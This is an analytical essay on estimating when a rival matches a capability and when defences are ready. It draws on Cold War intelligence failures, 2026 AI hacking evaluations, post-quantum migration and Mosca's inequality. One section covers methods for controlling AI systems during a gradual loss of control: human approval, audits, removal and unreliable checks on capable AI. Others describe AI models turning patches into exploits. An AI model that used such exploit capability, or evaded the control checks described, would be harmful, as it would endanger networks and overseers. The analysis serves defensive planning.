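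Groves's caution made sense as a decision. If he carried on and there was no German bomb, he wasted some effort, but if he stopped and there was one, the Allies might lose London. Even a 5% chance could justify continuing. But an official who thinks this way has little reason to keep the estimate up to date, and the possibility of a German bomb was frightening enough to justify almost anything. Meanwhile, the project's purpose was changing from deterring Germany to bombing Japan, which had no atomic weapons. Only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, left the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos when it became clear that there was no race.

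### The first Soviet bomb

American analysts made the opposite error with the Soviet Union. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces the forecasts of the Office of Reports and Estimates, which became the CIA's analytical arm. In October 1946 its analysts expected the first Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. By December 1947 they doubted that it would come before 1953. In July 1948 they called mid-1953 "the most probable date" and mid-1950 the earliest possible one, and they repeated this on 24 August 1949. Five days later the Soviet Union tested a bomb in Kazakhstan.

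The most probable date was almost four years too late, and even the earliest possible date was about ten months too late. Steury observes that the forecasts became more precise and less accurate as the analysts worked on them.

Much of the error came from the estimate of Soviet uranium ore. Prewar geological surveys suggested that the Soviet Union had little good ore, and the analysts treated this as a limit on the whole programme. They then received strong evidence against it from a source inside a chemical plant at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, who reported that the plant was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. The United States made only three to five tons a year. Calcium that pure had no plausible use except separating uranium metal from its ore, and 30 tons a month was enough to produce up to 60 tons of uranium a month.

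At that rate the Soviets would have used up their known uranium in three or four years, so either the calcium reports or the geological figures were misleading. The analysts trusted the geological figures and concluded in June 1947 that the Soviet programme was going badly, and that even in the worst case the first bomb could not come before January 1950. In fact, Soviet miners had been digging usable ore in the Urals since at least 1946. Steury suggests that the analysts, most of whom were scientists, may have been uncomfortable with evidence from spies.

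The analysts also assumed that the Soviets would need about as long as the Americans had. But the Soviets had German specialists, a published American account of the bomb project, their own spies inside it, and the knowledge that a bomb was possible. Espionage alone saved them a year or two, according to Burr (2009), who edited a collection of the declassified documents. In 1950 the CIA's analysts still believed that the Soviets had gained nothing from spying on the project. They had also assumed, without good evidence, that Western export restrictions were leaving Soviet laboratories short of equipment. Anyone estimating when a rival will match an AI model could make both mistakes, by using the leader's own development time as the guide or by assuming that export controls must be working.

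(Steury is less reliable on the German case. He writes in passing that Heisenberg was on the verge of building a bomb when the Americans captured him, which contradicts the Alsos findings. His account of the Soviet forecasts does not depend on this.)

The forecast gave Washington little reason to hurry. None of the office's roughly 80 estimates between 1946 and 1949 was devoted to the Soviet bomb. But other officials had prepared for an earlier date. Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, wanted a way to detect foreign tests to avoid an "atomic Pearl Harbor", and by the spring of 1949 the Air Force was running a basic detection network. On 3 September one of its weather planes picked up radioactive dust between Japan and Alaska. The network's 111 earlier alerts had all come from natural causes.

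The CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told a congressional committee that the agency had been wrong by only "a few months". That was roughly true of the agency's earliest date, mid-1950, but the committee's chairman then read out its most probable date, mid-1953. Analysts who give both kinds of date should say beforehand which one is their forecast. Otherwise they can claim credit for whichever turns out closer.

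The surprise then pushed opinion the other way and was one reason for *NSC 68*, a government paper of April 1950 that called for a huge increase in military spending. Air Force analysts had estimated in October 1949 that Soviet bombers could deliver atomic weapons to the north-western United States. Burr notes that the Soviets had only a handful of deliverable weapons at the end of 1951 and did not produce them in quantity until 1953.

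### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that can carry a nuclear warhead to another continent. Two months later it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Many Americans came to believe that the Soviets would soon have far more ICBMs than the United States, and called the difference the "missile gap".

*Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 2011) compares the forecasts with what later analysis found. The table gives the actual number of Soviet launchers, the number the intelligence agencies forecast in an estimate approved in February 1960, and the higher figures the Air Force preferred for later years.

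| | Actual launchers | Joint forecast | Air Force forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The analysts had the technology about right. An expert panel correctly judged the weight of the first Soviet missile and the size of its warhead. In 1959 the panel noticed that the Soviets had carried out only 25 tests, rather than the 30 to 40 it had expected, and rightly concluded that they were not running a crash programme.

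The analysts wrongly assumed that the Soviets would build a missile in large numbers because they kept testing it. The Soviets had the capability on time, but the missile was huge and its fuel could not stay in the tank for long, so their leaders decided to deploy only a few and wait for a smaller model. An AI assessor could make a similar mistake by treating a laboratory's success in a hacking test as evidence that a state has the teams, targets and infrastructure for large-scale attacks.

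Soviet secrecy made the mistake hard to correct. The Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, announced in February 1959 that his country was mass-producing ICBMs, and CIA analysts accepted this as fact in a paper that June. But by April 1960 a working group searching for the missiles had examined about 95 suspected launch sites and confirmed only the test range. CIA analysts used American contractors' knowledge of building such sites to estimate that 500 missiles would need up to half a million construction workers, who should have been easy to detect. The Air Force replied that the agencies were looking in the wrong places. The CIA could not prove otherwise because most of the country was still unphotographed.

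The Air Force also stood to gain from a large Soviet threat. Bird and Bird report in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* that the services took positions that reflected their expected share of the defence budget. The Army and Navy's much lower figures fit this pattern, since those services would have gained less from a race in long-range missiles. In June 1961 they forecast 100 to 200 launchers for mid-1963. But self-interest cannot be the whole explanation, because the CIA's preferred forecast in 1960 was 400.

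Satellite photographs settled the question. The first successful mission of the Corona satellite programme, in August 1960, brought back more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 flights of the U-2 spy plane. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, reported that Khrushchev was bluffing, and satellite photographs taken that summer supported his report. *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961), dated 21 September and since published by the State Department, cut the agencies' estimate of current Soviet strength to between 10 and 25 launchers. That was still somewhat high, but its forecast of 75 to 125 for mid-1963 included the actual number, 91. The Air Force dissented again and forecast about 250.

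The earlier estimates had done harm. The pressure to find the missiles led to the U-2 flight that the Soviets shot down on 1 May 1960, which ended the flights over Soviet territory. After the Soviet successes of 1957, Washington started or sped up about a dozen strategic attack programmes. By 1961, and probably by 1959, the gap was in America's favour. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) argues that the estimates contributed to the crisis but did not cause it, because Soviet missile tests and space flights had alarmed everyone. The agency was defending its own record, but the argument is plausible, since the alarm began in 1957 and the estimate in the table dates from more than two years later.

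### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The United States announced in November 1969 that it was ending its offensive biological weapons programme and destroyed its stockpiles over the next few years. In 1972 both superpowers signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons. The British had proposed on-site inspections, but the American and Soviet negotiators left them out of the text.

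At the end of 1971, while the treaty was taking shape, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its own programme. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) describes 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, some of them in a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. At least seven or eight plants could make thousands of tons of agents within a year of an order. The delivery systems could not reach the continental United States apart from Alaska, so the likely targets were in Europe and China.

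No detailed Western forecast of this programme from before 1989 seems to be public, so we cannot check how accurate such forecasts were, as we can for missiles. The existence of Soviet biological weapons was no secret. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, notes that a Soviet marshal all but admitted to having them in a 1938 speech, and that two captured German intelligence officers told the Americans a good deal about the programme in 1945. But the West missed how much the programme grew after the treaty. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, dates the full disclosure to the defections of senior scientists in 1989 and 1992.

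The first of them, Vladimir Pasechnik, ran one of the research institutes and defected to Britain in October 1989, almost 18 years after the expansion began. A weapons laboratory can be harder to identify in satellite photographs than a missile base, because it has no launch pads and can look like any other pharmaceutical institute.

The danger remained after the United States and Britain learned of the programme. Their leaders and diplomats pressed Moscow about it up to 15 times between May 1990 and July 1991, but Mikhail Gorbachev repeatedly denied that it existed. Leitenberg adds that three military laboratories were still closed to outsiders in 2014.

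Soviet officials may have misjudged their rival too. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American weapons research. After the 1969 announcement they used a double agent to suggest that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive programme. Other parts of the government found out in early 1971 and had the operation shut down by mid-year. In a 2012 book summarised in the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, Leitenberg and Zilinskas thought the deception might have strengthened an existing Soviet belief that the Americans were cheating.

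By 2014 Leitenberg had concluded from interviews with former Soviet officials and scientists that it did not affect Moscow's decision. He also points out that Communist Party papers from 1986 to 1992 never mention it, but this is weak evidence because the papers begin about 15 years after the decision. Zilinskas cautions that all documents on the programme from that time remain classified, and that the scientists who have spoken about it were too junior to know why the leadership acted. He instead attributes the expansion to leading Soviet biologists, who used military arguments to win money for genetic engineering because their field had fallen behind.

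### Catching up with Claude Mythos Preview

The fifth case began in April 2026, when Anthropic revealed Claude Mythos Preview. American officials and executives were then relying on estimates that the United States led China in AI by six to twelve months. If that lead applied to Mythos, a Chinese developer would catch up between October 2026 and April 2027. Applying the estimates to a single model stretches them a little, since they concerned AI as a whole.

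| Date (2026) | Event | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview becomes the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network | Independent test |
| June | The Chinese security company 360 claims to have a comparable tool | Company's claim |
| 30 June | Tech.co reports that GLM-5.2 finds flaws as well as Mythos | Researchers' claim, reported in the press |
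| July | US government testers find GLM-5.2 well behind Mythos Preview on two hacking tests | Government test |
| 16 July | Moonshot releases Kimi K3, which completes The Last Ones in one of ten attempts | Government test, published later |
| 13 September | China's minister of state security names Mythos as a threat, as Stan reports | Official statement |
| 23 October | Moonshot offers Kimi K3.1 Pro, which British testers later judge comparable to Mythos 5 in attacks on simulated networks | Government test, published in December |

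A planner who took the June reports at face value would have concluded that China had caught up in under three months. If the standard was reliable performance, that conclusion was about four months too early. Dating R from the statement by 360 would require an outside test of the tool, because a security company has an obvious commercial reason to say that its product matches the best in the world.

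Whether the six-to-twelve-month forecast held depends on what counts as catching up. If one success in ten is enough, both ends of the forecast were too long, because Kimi K3 managed that about three months after Mythos Preview. If the standard is similar performance across attacks on whole networks, six months was about right and twelve was too long. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out roughly six months after Mythos Preview and matched Mythos 5, a newer model that was presumably at least as capable as Mythos Preview.

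Kimi K3 did badly at turning flaws in Chrome into working attacks, and the published tests do not yet show that any Chinese model has caught up in this skill. Tests of Kimi K3.1 Pro can't show whether one has, because Moonshot weakened it in the public version.

Opinion changed much faster than the measurements did. A week after Kimi K3's release, DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) reported that China had gone from as much as five years behind to just a few months behind. This was based partly on general benchmarks, where Kimi K3 rivalled Claude Fable 5. Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, told DW that some Chinese models might resemble pupils who have learned to pass tests without fully understanding the subject. The Chrome results are consistent with her warning, at least for hacking.

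### Where the errors came from

Assessors in several of these cases filled gaps in their knowledge with their own side's experience. This worked badly for predicting the rival's choices. Compton assumed that German leaders would judge a bomb worth the effort because American scientists did, and the CIA assumed that the Soviets would follow an American timetable. It worked much better for estimating physical requirements. The CIA's missile analysts used American experience to work out how many workers a large force would need, and the absence of those workers was a good clue that the force didn't exist.

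Even this use of experience may become less reliable with AI. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) argue that American research used to be a good guide to what other countries could achieve, because everyone relied on the same science and similar numbers of human experts. They say that no theory predicts what a rival could find by setting 100,000 AI agents to work on a problem, and they want the United States to run such searches itself to find out. Two of them work at Los Alamos National Laboratory, and their laboratories would do the work, so they have an interest in this recommendation. The Soviet bomb also suggests that they overstate how good a guide American research used to be, because American experience was a poor guide to timing even when all the researchers were human.

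They also give examples of how badly a steady trend can mislead. Between 1994 and 2016, researchers' accuracy in predicting the structure of the most complex proteins rose from about 14% to 32%. An analyst who extended that line would have expected near-experimental accuracy in the 2070s, but Google DeepMind's AlphaFold reached it within a few years. The missile analysts also extended a trend, from testing to deployment, but they predicted faster progress than occurred.

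Self-interest contributed to some of the errors. Compton wanted more resources, and the Air Force wanted bombers and missiles. AI companies on both sides now benefit from impressive claims about their own models or alarming ones about a competitor's. But self-interest doesn't explain the Soviet bomb forecast well. The analysts had no obvious reason to want a late date, but they were too confident in their uranium figures.

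Secrecy is harder to generalise about, because it hid both the strength of the Soviet biological programme and the weakness of the Soviet missile force. In the German case, the Allies could not rule out a hidden bomb project when there was none. In the case of the Soviet bomb, secrecy hid the mines in the Urals, but the calcium shipments had given analysts good reason to doubt their figures. An assessor facing a secretive rival should therefore widen the range of dates in both directions, and move the central estimate only if there is some other reason to. Generous and colleagues are right that a lack of public breakthroughs is not reassuring, because a country would hide any that gave it an advantage, but it is not evidence of a hidden breakthrough either.

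The biggest difference between the AI race and earlier ones is how much outsiders can test. American officials could not obtain a Soviet missile and test it, but British officials can download a Chinese model and test how well it attacks a simulated network. Such tests should limit errors about public models to months, whereas the earlier errors lasted years. Testing helps much less with models that a company or an army keeps private, and assessors of those models are in much the same position as the analysts of 1947.

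In each of the older cases, a new kind of observation did more to settle the question than further argument over the old evidence. The Allies captured German laboratories, the Air Force collected radioactive dust, satellites photographed launch sites, and a scientist walked into an embassy. Some of these observations happened because officials had funded them in advance. A government unsure what its rival has may learn more from a new way of observing it than from more forecasting.

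### How far five cases can take us

These cases show that intelligence agencies neither always exaggerate a rival's progress nor always underestimate it, since one counterexample disproves either rule. But they can't show which error is more common. If we count two of the four older cases as overestimates and two as underestimates, and treat them as a random sample, the true share of overestimates could be anywhere from about 7% to 93%.

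These cases are not a random sample, because historians and congressional committees study spectacular failures, while forecasts that came roughly true attract little attention. The choice of cases also affects the count of overestimates. In the mid-1950s Americans feared that the Soviets were building a large fleet of long-range bombers, and Bird and Bird note that this also proved false. If we replace the biological programme with this "bomber gap", three of the four older cases are overestimates.

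The cases also influenced one another. Three of them are US assessments of the Soviet Union, often made by the same agencies. The failure to foresee the 1949 test helped prompt a reorganisation of the CIA's analysts, who then worked on the missile estimates. Officials who have just been surprised may be quicker to believe in the next threat, so the errors of 1949 and 1960 are not independent evidence.

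A proper track record would include every forecast that agencies made before they knew the outcome, routine successes as well as disasters, each with a date, a probability and an agreed test. AI forecasts suit this kind of record because they can be checked so soon. For example, a forecast that gives a 50% chance that a Chinese developer will be able to break into the Zero Energy network by the end of March 2027 can be checked in less than four months, at least for public models.

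## Estimating when defences will be ready and how long the gap lasts

If a Chinese developer can break into a network like Zero Energy by the end of March 2027, the damage will depend partly on how many real networks are still vulnerable to the same attacks. The assessor therefore also needs to estimate D, the date when defences are ready.

A defence is ready when the people who need it are using it, not when somebody invents it. A software company may write a patch in an afternoon, but the patch doesn't protect a hospital until the hospital's staff install it.

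Readiness is also a matter of degree, so the assessor has to choose a threshold before naming a date. Suppose a company has 10,000 computers and has patched 90% of them. That may be enough to stop a virus that needs many unpatched machines to spread, but the 1,000 computers still vulnerable leave openings for a spy, who needs only one.

### How much warning defenders get

Defenders can often start work before the rival has the capability, because the leading developer has already shown what is coming. This is the point of the adaptation buffer. While only a few companies have a capability, everybody else knows roughly what attackers will soon be able to do. Call the date of the first clear warning W. The buffer runs from W to R, and the *lead time* of a defence runs from W to D, so

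exposure window = max(0, lead time − buffer)

If defenders have a six-month buffer and need ten months of lead time, the window is four months. Subtracting R from D gives the same result, but this version keeps the time defenders have separate from the time they need.

Toner suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. One is to delay wide availability, for example by keeping the best models private for a while. The other is to forecast the capability earlier, so that W comes before any model has it. She thought this had already happened for models that help novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had reported that its models were "on the cusp" of giving meaningful help.

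The buffer mainly benefits the leader's side. When China's minister of state security worried about Claude Mythos, the rival had developed the capability itself, so W and R were almost the same date. China had some warning of what criminals might later do with a similar open-weight model, but almost none of what the United States could do.

Most of the hacking lags measured since July 2026 suggest that the leader has a buffer of four to seven months. Models that run at home arrive not much later. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a finding from August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics chip match frontier performance within a year. A developer can add a little time by delaying the release of its weights. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Zhipu announced in August that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two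 weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards. A well-run office can install a patch in two weeks, but most defences take much longer.

The buffer can also disappear. Toner worries that somebody will find a technique that suddenly makes existing models much better at hacking. If people have already downloaded those models, the capability becomes widely available as soon as the technique does.

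The best-known official warning about timing came on 22 June 2026 from the heads of six cyber security agencies in the Five Eyes countries. They expected frontier models to exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence, and wrote that "the timeline is not years, it is months" (NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026)). They were describing the change in hacking as a whole and named no rival, particular capability or date by which defences had to be ready, so nobody can score the warning as a forecast. They advised taking unnecessary systems offline, replacing unsupported software and patching faster. They acknowledged that none of this was new, which suggests that the main obstacle is getting people to use existing defences.

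In August more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare, according to beSpacific's *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). The companies called this period "the defenders' window", as Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) reports. The best-known signatories sell AI models or cloud services and may profit from the urgency. But the measurements of how fast models can exploit a patch support their warning.

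### Avoiding, defending and remedying

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the path from a capability to a harm into five steps: somebody develops a capability, it spreads, somebody uses it, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Measures at the first two steps change the AI or who can get it, and mostly affect R. For example, a company might train a model to refuse dangerous requests. Measures at the last three steps, which the paper calls *adaptation*, reduce the harm even if the AI and its users stay the same, and affect D.

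Avoidance, defence and remedy can each reduce the harm from an attack that cuts off a hospital's electricity. *Avoidance* makes the attack harder to attempt or less attractive, for example through an agreement between states to track down and prosecute the attackers. *Defence* stops an attempted attack from succeeding, for example because the grid operator has patched its software. *Remedy* limits the damage from a successful attack, for example because the hospital has a backup generator or the grid operator has practised restarting the network.

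These measures can have very different lead times, so the assessor needs a separate D for each harm. The hospital may have its generator running long before the grid operator has replaced its old control software, so an assessor who treats patients as unprotected until the last software update will overstate the danger to them. The generator does nothing to prevent the theft of their medical records, and an assessor who counts it as the whole defence will miss that harm.

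Bernardi and colleagues offer the framework as a way to find possible defences. They do not try to rank them or say how long each would take, but they explain why societies are slow to adopt measures that experts already recommend. Too few people may know about the measures, institutions may lack money or staff, and countries may fail to coordinate. For example, governments took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood.

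### Software patches

A patch can reveal the flaw it repairs, because it shows what the programmers changed. An attacker who works out the flaw can use it against anyone who hasn't installed the patch. In June 2026 Anthropic published tests of how well its models could turn patches into attacks. Claude Mythos Preview built 8 working attacks from 18 Firefox patches and 8 from 21 patches for the core of Windows.

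The Windows attacks were all ready within 18 hours, according to SecurityWeek. A Windows patch typically takes seven days to reach 90% of the computers an organisation manages, and the forced restart that completes the installation typically comes on day 11. A typical organisation is therefore exposed for about ten days.

An outsider trying to take over the organisation during those ten days would first need another way in, because the Windows attacks gave full control only to a user who already had a limited account. Anthropic also acknowledged that a real campaign would take further work. But real attackers can move just as fast, with or without AI. Digital Today, citing a Google report, describes attacks on the AI development tool Langflow 20 hours after a flaw was disclosed, and on another program, Marimo, in under ten hours.

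The $1,000 Firefox attacks that GLM-5.3 built in Epoch AI's test are more worrying because they were ready before users could get the patch. Firefox's programmers publish fixes in its public source code before the update reaches users. Even a user who installed every update immediately would have been vulnerable, though the attacks needed the victim to click once. Zhipu also cannot take GLM-5.3 back from people who have downloaded it, whereas Anthropic can refuse to serve a customer who misuses Mythos.

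Many users do not update promptly. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* explains that the company normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix, to protect people who are slow to install it. That precaution is less useful if a model can work out the flaw from the fix. Organisations also have good reasons to delay. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) notes that their staff often need to test patches to avoid crashes, and that many fixes require shutting systems down for a while. A power station cannot restart its control system as easily as an office restarts a laptop, so the same flaw might leave the office exposed for ten days and the power station for months.

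An office never finishes patching its software, because new flaws keep appearing. If it needs one serious patch a month and is exposed for ten days each time, it is exposed about a third of the time. For this kind of defence, an assessor should estimate the share of time exposed as well as the length of each exposure.

### Replacing cryptography

New cryptography takes years to deploy. Computers use *public-key cryptography* to agree on secret keys and check digital signatures, which prove that a website or software update is genuine. A powerful enough quantum computer could break the common methods, RSA and elliptic curves. *Post-quantum cryptography* uses different mathematics that should resist such a computer.

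The US standards institute, NIST, ran a competition for post-quantum methods from 2016 to 2024. An executive order of June 2026 requires federal agencies to move their most sensitive systems to post-quantum encryption by the end of 2030 and to post-quantum signatures by the end of 2031, according to Cloudflare's *The post-quantum EO is an important milestone* (2026). If the agencies meet those deadlines, the whole process will have taken about 15 years, almost half of it after the competition ended. The pilot project alone runs until the end of 2027, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026). The order sets no binding deadline for operators of power grids and water systems.

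Some parts of the change can go faster. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, turned on post-quantum encryption by default in October 2022, before NIST had finished its standards. About three years later, 52% of human traffic to its network used this encryption, and heise's *Cloudflare Report* attributes the rapid growth to browser updates. A few companies make the browsers, so most users didn't have to do anything. By June 2026 the share was over two-thirds.

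Signatures are harder to upgrade because browsers, servers and the organisations that vouch for websites all have to change together. heise's *Cloudflare aims for full quantum security by 2029* describes Cloudflare's plan to start with connections to its customers' servers in mid-2026, extend to website visitors in mid-2027 and enterprise networks in early 2028, and finish in 2029. Cloudflare considers itself one of the earliest adopters, so 2029 is probably optimistic for everyone else.

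The two-thirds figure also overstates how safe the internet is. It covers browser traffic to one company and leaves out much of the equipment for which post-quantum products are still scarce, such as email servers, databases and routers. Cloudflare complains that the executive order never defines "transition". This matters because an attacker may be able to force a computer that supports the new encryption to use the old kind if it still accepts it. Similarly, servers kept the older web protocol SSLv3 running for compatibility, and the industry took years to turn it off after researchers found a serious flaw in it in 2014. For cryptography, D should be the date when computers stop accepting the old method, not the date when they start supporting the new one.

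### Mosca's inequality

Encryption has to be ready before the rival can break it, often by many years, because an attacker can record messages now and decrypt them later. The US National Security Agency (NSA) believes that adversaries are already doing this, in a passage quoted by Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*. Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, argued that systems protecting long-term secrets therefore need to migrate earlier than others. The rule that bears his name, *Mosca's inequality*, uses three numbers. Let x be the years for which information must stay secret, y the years needed to migrate, and z the years until somebody can break the current code. Some secrets will come out too early if

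x + y > z

Suppose a health service must keep each patient record secret for ten years, needs four years to migrate to new encryption, and expects its current encryption to last 12 years. It fails the test because ten plus four is more than 12, even though it would finish migrating eight years before anyone could break the old encryption. The last record sent under the old encryption goes out in year 4 and must stay secret until year 14, but an attacker who has stored it can read it from year 12. To avoid this, the service would have to migrate within two years.

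Signatures are usually different, because an attacker cannot use a forgery until they can make one. For signatures, x is roughly zero, so the inequality becomes y > z, the ordinary case of defences arriving after the rival.

Because z is uncertain, it is more useful to ask how likely the inequality is to hold. For the *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, Mosca and Piani (2025) surveyed 26 experts, who put the chance of a code-breaking quantum computer at 28–49% within ten years and 51–70% within 15. The chance that the inequality holds is therefore 28–49% for an organisation whose x and y add up to ten years, and 51–70% if they add up to 15. Mosca runs a company that specialises in post-quantum security, and 26 experts is a small panel. Most importantly, the survey covers only quantum computers, and somebody might break the code another way.

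### The December 2026 announcements

AI researchers found weaknesses of this other kind in 2026. On 2 December the NSA urged the owners of America's most sensitive systems to speed up their migration immediately, because AI companies had reported discoveries that affected some cryptography in use. The same day, Amazon, Apple, Google and five other companies supported faster migration in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

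In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always been there, but they do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies did not name the affected methods. Tsai reports that Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, who had received a briefing, advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was at risk.

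Officials in Britain and the United States said there was no immediate threat, though the American wording was narrower. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) quotes three US agencies as saying that the advances did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat", which does not rule out an attack on a few valuable targets.

Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to take several more years to migrate their own systems, but they now intend to finish by the middle of 2027, and to move critical systems sooner. Google's target had been 2029. An organisation that is worried enough and has enough money and engineers can therefore shorten its lead time a lot, but a water company that has to wait for its suppliers can't. The two AI companies have only announced their new dates, and nobody will know until the middle of 2027 whether they have met them.

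Faster migration doesn't protect messages that an attacker has already recorded. Suppose, for illustration, that a rival will be able to break the health service's old encryption in two years, and that the service cuts its migration from four years to six months. Its records must stay secret for ten years, so the secrecy period plus the migration time falls from 14 years to 10.5, still far above two. The rival could read any record it had stored from the past eight years before that record's secrecy period ended. The service would protect only the records it sent after migrating.

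The announcements may also have brought R forward. Two companies found weaknesses separately, so a third could probably do so too, and it now knows there is something to find. Soviet physicists benefited similarly from knowing that an atomic bomb was possible. The companies are keeping their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries secret, which should slow a rival down but also prevents outsiders from working out how much of the buffer is already gone.

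The replacement cryptography could also turn out to have weaknesses. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how researchers used Mythos Preview in July 2026 to significantly weaken HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature method. No production system was using HAWK, so this was a success for testing. Otto reports that Anthropic then published an attack on the mathematics behind two of NIST's finished standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, in the week of the NSA's warning. The attack did not break either standard in practice and was unrelated to the weaknesses described in the joint statement, but Anthropic said it was "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics over the long run. An assessor should therefore allow some chance that organisations will have to migrate twice.

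### Medical countermeasures

The best-known lead time for a medical defence comes from Covid-19. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and Britain authorised the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine that December, about 11 months later. Development was exceptionally fast, and it built on years of earlier work on related viruses and on the vaccine technology. Even rich countries then took until well into 2021 to vaccinate most adults.

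Scientists cannot design a vaccine for an unknown engineered virus until they have identified it, which will probably be after the attack, so D almost always comes after R for that defence. Toner lists several possible preparations that don't depend on knowing the virus, such as stockpiles of protective equipment, disease monitoring and drugs that work against many viruses. She also mentions screening DNA orders, which would make it harder for an attacker to obtain the materials. These defences can be ready before an attack, but their lead times differ greatly. A government can order masks from existing factories, while a broad antiviral drug requires a research programme that may fail.

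Toner presents these as examples from a non-specialist, not as a plan. An assessor would need biologists and manufacturers to put dates on them.

### Methods for controlling AI systems

Bernardi and colleagues also apply their framework to a gradual loss of control, in which institutions hand over more and more decisions to AI because doing so seems more efficient. Governments could avoid some of this by restricting AI in high-stakes roles until developers show that it is trustworthy, much as regulators require trials of new drugs. They could defend against bad decisions by requiring human approval and audits. The remedy would be the power to remove a harmful AI system from its role.

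A government can set a date for rules like these, but the rules work only if people can tell whether the AI is behaving properly. Bernardi and colleagues expect this to become harder as systems produce work that humans struggle to check, and institutions may then have to rely on AI auditors. Nobody can credibly predict when a method will make such checks reliable on systems more capable than people, and there is no agreed test for whether such a method is ready.

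A government can patch its own power grid whatever the rival does, but it often can't deploy a technique for controlling the rival's AI, which helps only if the rival uses it. The date when defences are ready (D) therefore depends partly on the rival's choices. The assessor should state the chance that no adequate method will be in use by the end of the planning period, rather than invent an average date.

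### A worked example

When both dates can be estimated, the assessor can combine them. In this invented example, a rival will be able to attack a national power grid in about seven months, with a standard deviation of three months, and the grid's defences will be ready in about 12 months, with a standard deviation of four months. The *standard deviation* measures how widely the possible dates spread around the average. If both dates follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, there is about a two-thirds chance that the rival gains this ability between months 4 and 10, and the same chance that the defences are ready between months 8 and 16. We assume for now that the two dates are independent, so learning that the rival is early would not change the estimate for the defences.

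The average gap, D − R, is 12 − 7 = 5 months. To find its standard deviation, square the two separate ones, add them and take the square root:

√(3² + 4²) = 5 months

A gap of zero is therefore one standard deviation below the average. A normally distributed quantity is above that point 84% of the time, so there is an 84% chance that the rival builds advanced AI before the defences are ready.

The expected exposure is a little longer than five months, because in the other 16% of cases the defences come first and the exposure counts as zero, not as a negative number. With an average gap μ and a standard deviation σ, the formula is

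expected exposure = μ × Φ(μ/σ) + σ × φ(μ/σ)

Here Φ is the proportion of the area under a standard bell curve that is below a given point, and φ is the curve's height there. At one standard deviation these are 0.841 and 0.242, so the expected exposure is 5 × 0.841 + 5 × 0.242 = 5.4 months.

The same steps show what happens if the dates change.

| Case | Average gap (months) | Standard deviation of gap | Chance of a gap | Expected exposure (months) |
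|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 5 | 5 | 84% | 5.4 |
| Defences ready 4 months sooner | 1 | 5 | 58% | 2.5 |
| Rival delayed by 2 months | 3 | 5 | 73% | 3.8 |
| Baseline, with a correlation of 0.5 | 5 | 3.6 | 92% | 5.1 |

Bringing the defences forward by four months removes 2.9 months of expected exposure, and delaying the rival by two months removes 1.6. Bringing the defences forward by two months would also remove 1.6. The four-month change removes slightly less per month because each further month is more likely to be unnecessary, with the defences already coming first without it. In this model, the choice between the two should depend on how much money and effort a month of each would take.

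The last row drops the assumption that the two dates are independent. Faster AI progress might help both the rival and the defenders, who could use it to find and fix flaws, so the two dates would tend to be early or late together. A correlation of 0.5 reduces the standard deviation of the gap to √(3² + 4² − 2 × 0.5 × 3 × 4), or 3.6 months. This smaller spread makes defenders less likely to finish first, so the chance of a gap rises to 92%. It also makes very long gaps rarer, so the expected exposure falls slightly. The correlation could also be negative if, for example, a mathematical discovery helped a rival break the old encryption and forced defenders to redesign the new kind. With a correlation of −0.5, the chance of a gap is 79% and the expected exposure is 5.7 months.

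The bell curve is also a doubtful assumption, because large projects finish very late more often than very early. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the defenders run into a serious problem and need another year. This raises the chance of a gap only from 84% to 86%, but it raises the expected exposure from 5.4 months to 6.6, so an assessor who looked only at the chance of a gap would miss most of the effect.

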